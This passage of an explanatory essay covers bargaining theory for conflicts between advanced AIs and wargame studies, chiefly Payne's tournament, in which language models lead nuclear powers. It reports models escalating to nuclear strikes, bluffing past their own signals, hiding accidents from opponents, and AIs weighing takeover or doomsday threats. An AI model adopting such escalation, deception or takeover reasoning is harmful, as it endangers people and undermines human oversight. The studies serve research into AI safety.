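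Each assistant could submit a stubborn program, which always demands its owner's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which makes the same demand but gives in to a stubborn program. If those are the only programs the rival might use, an assistant does best to submit the stubborn one whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that the rival's is flexible. If both assistants think so, both submit stubborn programs and the owners never meet. This happens even though each program can read the other perfectly, because the assistants choose their programs before any reading takes place.

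An AI might instead promise to withdraw its demand if it finds that the two demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni doubts that this would always work, because a rival that expects the withdrawal can exploit it by demanding more. Each AI may therefore prefer a demand that it can't withdraw.

Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments. If the AIs' first commitments clash, they use a second bargaining process, and if that also fails, a third. These layers make war less likely if the AIs' demands stay the same. But the AIs could still clash at every layer, and the prospect of a second chance may change what they demand in the first.

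The earlier game of Chicken, with war worth −100 and a 4 percent chance of war, shows how. Suppose that when both AIs are hard, a second process acts as a safeguard. It usually gives each of them 50, but 10 percent of the time it fails and they go to war. If both are hard, each can now expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. Being hard is therefore better whatever the other does, since an AI gets 80 instead of 50 if the other is soft, and 35 instead of 20 if the other is hard. Both AIs are now always hard, so the chance of war rises from 4 to 10 percent even though the safeguard usually works.

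### Redirecting threats at something harmless

A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats less destructive when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published it and coined the name in 2017.

B might threaten to wreck A's datacentres unless A hands some of them over. A could redesign itself to care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as B simulating clouds, than about protecting its datacentres. B can then threaten to simulate clouds instead. If A refuses the demand and B carries out this threat, every datacentre survives.

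For this to work, A has to give in to threats about clouds as often as it would have given in to threats about datacentres, or B would go back to threatening the datacentres. B also has to be able to verify that A cares about clouds, and the new threat can't take more of B's resources to carry out than the old one. A may have to start caring about clouds before it decides how to bargain, because an AI that already knows the threats are harmless could become more stubborn or demand more.

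Surrogate goals can redirect violence meant to make A give in, but they don't help if B wants to capture A's datacentres or disable a future rival.

### Deals that are better however the AIs would have bargained

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off and sometimes leaves them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. They considered players who act through representatives and can jointly agree to change what the representatives want. If the representatives bargain over the altered goals just as they would have over the real ones, the players can guarantee themselves a better result without predicting what the representatives will do or agreeing on what is fair.

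Two AIs could apply this idea by making the same demands as before and settling any clash with a simulated war. They would still have to trust the simulation and the loser's promise to accept the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version also requires each side to see what the other's representative really wants. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) doubt that this is possible when the parties make the decisions themselves, and study promises that anyone can check afterwards from the parties' actions.

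In the main example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. If both claim it by announcement, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. Before acting, the countries agree on what each pair of written answers will lead to. Each then writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their answers together. If both write "announcement", each now gets 3.2. If only one writes "navy", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both write "navy", they go to war only part of the time.

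These gains are possible because a country gains more from controlling the whole seaway than the other loses. If the countries agree to let a weighted lottery decide which of them gets all of it, they have more to share. The new game keeps roughly the same pattern of incentives, so each country should write down what it would otherwise have done, and both come out ahead if they do.

This method can't improve the Chicken example in the same way, because A and B already divide the whole prize whenever they don't fight. Making war less harmful without changing anything else would change the AIs' incentives and might lead them to be hard more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements exist in many more games if both sides can prove what they would have done and agree on a better outcome for each case, but this again requires transparency. They also prove that deciding whether any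 promise to give up certain options would help is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Such promises also need to be enforced, by a court or through reputation, and there may be no court over two AIs that together control the world.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use *renegotiation programs*, which each contain a default strategy and a proposal for what to do if the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome. If both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow the defaults. Two stubborn scheduling assistants could both propose slot 3, so that each owner gets 1 instead of nothing.

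In a more alarming case from DiGiovanni, A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50 percent share for its own values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Renegotiation programs could let both AIs keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without doomsday devices. They may still fight, but one of them could win instead of both being destroyed.

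DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the AIs believe, each AI will be willing to use such a program. They also prove that each will accept a fallback that guarantees it at least the worst it could get from any efficient outcome. In the Chicken example, that minimum is 20. If the AIs kept their old demands and war was worth −100 to each, replacing war with 20 for each would raise each AI's expected payoff from 44 to 48.8.

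But the AIs might not keep their old demands. With this fallback, an AI that makes a hard demand gets 80 against a soft one and 20 against another hard one, so it never does worse than it would with a soft demand. If both AIs therefore always make hard demands, the fallback prevents war, but each AI is certain to get only 20, so both still lose, though less than in mutual destruction.

DiGiovanni accepts that AIs may demand more when they expect a fallback to protect them, and that a rival may therefore refuse to take part. One remedy is a rule that A must make the same demand whether or not B takes part. Under a stricter rule, A would demand only what it would have demanded had it known from the start that B would not take part. An AI that demands 60 percent in either case, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known this, follows the first rule and breaks the second. Researchers have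 not settled which rule is necessary.

The proofs also assume that the AIs commit independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Each must also believe that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need independent commitments, but says that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because its unconditional fallback encourages rivals to exploit it. The AIs could also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. The 2024 result partly solves this by guaranteeing a minimum, but doesn't ensure that they agree on anything better.

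DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by people, but he worries that early AIs or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Developers could avoid this by writing an exception in advance, as long as it didn't also give a misaligned AI an excuse to change its values.

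DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to test models for commitments and reasoning that would rule out such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports some initial tests and work on the open theoretical questions, but says that very limited capacity is holding back progress.

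## What current AI systems do when set against each other

Bargaining theory can show how two AIs could avoid a ruinous war, but not how often they would. Researchers have looked for evidence on this by setting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, against each other in simulated crises.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which language models ran eight nations through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear strikes, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it. Later work found large differences between models. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude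 3.5 Sonnet.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines contests between two AIs in much more detail. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

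On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The two models' actions took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked on a scale from −95 to 1,000, though the models saw only verbal descriptions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Another 11 used diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The remaining ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital.

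The side that chose the higher-ranked action gained territory, and the bigger the difference between the two actions, the more it gained. A side that got five points ahead won at once. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had chosen it knew the escalation was unintended.

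### How often the models escalated

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further. In 16 games, at least one side threatened strategic strikes on cities or went further. Payne ranks those threats above tactical strikes, so the 20 games may include some in which one side threatened cities but neither side used a nuclear weapon.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

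| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Three choices led to all-out war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two choices were GPT-5.2's, a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and an accident escalated each to all-out war.

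No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. They made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent chose a milder action on the next turn only 27 percent of the time. Opponents did so even less often after tactical nuclear use. Payne puts the rate at 18 percent in the main text, but one of his tables gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, and his article *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25 percent.

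These figures don't necessarily mean that nuclear threats fail to deter AIs. Payne writes in one passage that signals let the models communicate within a turn, but in another that a model saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn. If the second account is right, a threat always came too late to affect the move it was meant to prevent. The models also lacked the tools that make settlements possible in most of the theory, because they couldn't read each other's code or make promises that the simulation would enforce.

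The simulation imposed accidents at random, and at least one happened in 18 of the 21 games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* instead describes them as cases in which the models went beyond what their own reasoning recommended. The models could choose whether to tell their opponents about an accident. Payne had prompted them to consider it, but no model ever disclosed one, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

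This apparent failure of communication is what one would expect from Fearon's argument about cheap talk. A side that had escalated on purpose could also call it an accident, so its opponent would have had little reason to believe the excuse.

### Why no game ended in mutual destruction

Payne's games often escalated, but he reports none that ended in mutual destruction. Under his rules, that outcome required both sides to choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Every game had a winner, and 18 or 19 ended in a knockout, depending on which of his figures is right.

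The absence of mutual destruction in the tournament is weak evidence of how likely it would be in a real war. The two sides made about 658 choices, and only three resulted in all-out war. If every choice had the same small chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that two such choices would coincide anywhere in the tournament was less than 1 percent. The choices surely weren't independent, but mutual destruction under the rule still required an unlikely coincidence.

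A real victim could also retaliate after the attack. In Payne's game, a strike could win enough territory to end the game immediately, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out strikes came on the last turn. The other side had no further turn in which to respond, so a secure second-strike force, which is important to deterrence between real nuclear powers, would not have helped it.

The scoring also ignored most of the damage. Each side lost about 23 percent of its conventional forces per turn if both used tactical nuclear weapons, and 70 percent if both chose all-out war. These losses made it harder to keep fighting but didn't count against the winner, so a state could win after several turns of nuclear war that left it much worse off than before the crisis.

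The two sides could never both lose when judged by territory alone, because one side's gain was the other's loss. They had no bargaining range, as with two purely spiteful AIs. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post about the study, makes a similar objection, arguing that the models were ruthless because the rules rewarded territory and gave no credit for making peace or for the planet's survival.

The scoring is a good reason not to treat the results as a test of whether AIs would settle, but it can't fully explain them, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game lasted the full 40 turns, even though one side was slowly losing ground and could have escalated to recover it.

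### Whether Alpha and Beta were equal

Of the two states, Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) and Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16). The simulation gave the models figures adjusted for factors such as readiness, which put Alpha at 57 percent of the states' combined nuclear power and 39 percent of their conventional power.

Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models, or 56 percent. If both sides were equally likely to win, Alpha would win at least 10 games about 41 percent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with equal power, but also with a true chance of Alpha winning anywhere from about 31 to 78 percent.

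Alpha was also the aggressor in every game, so its results reflect both its forces and its role. More importantly, Payne didn't vary the two states' starting forces from game to game, so his tournament can't show whether equal states are more or less likely than unequal ones to escalate or to destroy each other.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. Payne says that it lost despite having nuclear superiority, but it didn't have superiority in all four games. The reasoning that he quotes from one of them shows Claude playing Alpha, which left GPT-5.2 with Beta's smaller arsenal. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says more cautiously that willingness to escalate often mattered more than raw capability. That fits the rules, which awarded territory mainly for choosing a higher-ranked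 action.

The three games in which a model played its own copy are the closest thing to a contest between equally skilled AIs, and they included both restraint and rapid escalation. Gemini's game lasted nine turns. Claude's lasted seven, and the copy playing Alpha came back from almost certain defeat by threatening to destroy cities, while the other copy made a much milder nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's game was the 40-turn stalemate.

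In Claude's game, the two copies had different roles and different information about their forces, and they chose differently on the deciding turn. This gives some reason to doubt that similar AIs would avoid a clash by making the same choice. Two real AIs trained in the same way would probably also be in different circumstances.

### What changed when there was a deadline

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

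| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. In one game, a winner-take-all contest for rare minerals, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won.

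This made sense under the rules of the game. If losing by a little is as bad as losing by a lot, a side about to lose should take any gamble that might save it, and on the last turn it has no retaliation to fear. An AI in a real conflict would usually have to worry about what happens after any deadline. But it could face a similar situation if a rival was about to overtake it for good, as in a preventive war.

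The deadline may not have caused all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, Payne told the models that their opponent was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, he told them that defeat would destroy their political system and that they had to consider all options. All three all-out wars happened in these two scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

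The timing suggests that fear of a first strike mattered at least as much as the deadline. Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 of a possible 15, and one of GPT-5.2's accidents happened on turn 5 of the same scenario. The scenario also put both sides in the position of Schelling's two gunfighters. Yet Claude, playing it against Gemini, began by returning to pre-crisis positions because it doubted the warning of an attack, and it went on to win.

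Payne also found that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity when one state was overtaking the other. He counts this as support for the theory that shifts in power cause wars. But in one of these games, Claude's reasoning refers to an instruction that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may have been following the prompt rather than working out the logic of preventive war themselves.

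### Bluffing and misreading

Payne's games offer some evidence about how AIs handle private information. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had signalled in 60 to 70 percent of its actions, a pattern that resembles "last-mile betrayal". Its opponents could see this record but still failed to adjust.

GPT-5.2's best-known surprise is less clearly a deception. In the game about the survival of its regime, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini came to predict restraint. On turn 19, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes instead. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation. However, GPT-5.2 signaled the same strikes it chose that turn, and the escalation to all-out war was an accident.

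Claude forecast most accurately of the three models, but it also threatened strategic strikes most often. Its predictions missed by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude was the only model that never reached all-out war, so its forecasting skill may have helped it judge how far it could go. Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result gives some reason to doubt that better prediction alone would lead AIs to settle.

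### Role-play and other objections

A language model that plays a president may be imitating how presidents behave in books rather than showing what it would do itself. Payne based his two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and he told the models that the leader of one state, Beta, was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. He replies that if the Cold War setting had determined the results, the models should have behaved alike, but they behaved in distinct ways whichever state they played.

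This reply shows that the models' own tendencies affected how they played, but not that they would act the same way outside the game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to strike in a game is therefore a poor guide to whether it would recommend a strike when it thinks the question is serious.

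Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a serious problem for using the games to study human wars, but it matters much less for studying what AIs would do to each other, since the players are AIs. Panda and Reddie also suspect that the models learned to escalate from their training data, which includes a great deal of writing about deterrence and coercion and relatively little about calming a crisis.

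Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident in all of his findings, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date, as its successor came out before either of the other two models, which *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, he says that nobody is putting a chatbot in charge of missiles, but that such models already advise the people who plan strategy. According to Jacobs, Payne also stresses that the study doesn't prove current systems are dangerous.

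### What happens when the game is different

The best evidence that Payne's results depend on his rules comes from League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They set AI players against each other as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, and they were given no goals. The players avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations.

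League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance of power in its favour. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

Researchers rarely vary the two sides' relative strength. Here they did, and it seems to have mattered much less than changing Red's goal. But they ran each version only a few times and describe the shift in power as slight, so a large imbalance could still have a large effect. They also can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the missing goals or the freedom to invent moves.

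*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* uses a far more unequal game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and it can win by launching them and destroying Beta, with no risk of retaliation. This is close to the extreme case in which bargaining theory predicts that the weaker side gets almost nothing. But the study varied the language of the prompt, not the balance of power, so it doesn't show whether Beta would be safer if it were stronger.

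In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes a different pattern in simulations of future wars involving the United States, China and Russia. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and had it weigh escalation against restraint over hundreds of runs. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and the use usually stayed limited. One side seldom won decisively, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

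If wars between AIs followed that pattern, both sides would lose in most of them, but they would not both be destroyed. However, Keay gives no figures, and the materials he supplied may have steered the model towards such endings.

Some models look less alarming in games where both sides can gain. Payne describes an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, in which language models made nearly 32,000 choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, even when others took advantage of them. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against uncooperative ones, while Claude adapted flexibly. Some models will therefore cooperate if the rules reward it, but a rival may exploit their cooperation.

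### What this can show about more capable AIs

The models in these experiments had no goals at stake beyond the ones the game gave them, so they lost nothing outside the game if both fictional states were destroyed. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton University whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as people do. An AI with the goal of filling the universe with something would have a strong reason to avoid a war that might end its chance of doing so, and could therefore be much more cautious than a chatbot playing a president.

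But League and Dawson's results point the other way. Their players kept the peace while they were free to choose their own goals, and stopped once one of them, Red, was given a fixed goal that the other would not accept. An AI with firm goals of its own might behave more like Red did after receiving its instructions than before. Much would then depend on whether the AI could reach its goals through compromise, which Red's instructions discouraged.

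A real conflict between AIs of similar power would be better evidence than any of these games, but none of these studies reports one. Researchers could also improve the experiments by varying only the balance of forces between games, offering both sides something to gain from a deal, letting them make binding agreements, and allowing a side to retaliate after an attack. They would also need many more games. Reliably detecting whether equal power cut the rate of mutual destruction from 10 percent to 5 percent would take about 430 games with equal forces and another 430 with unequal ones.
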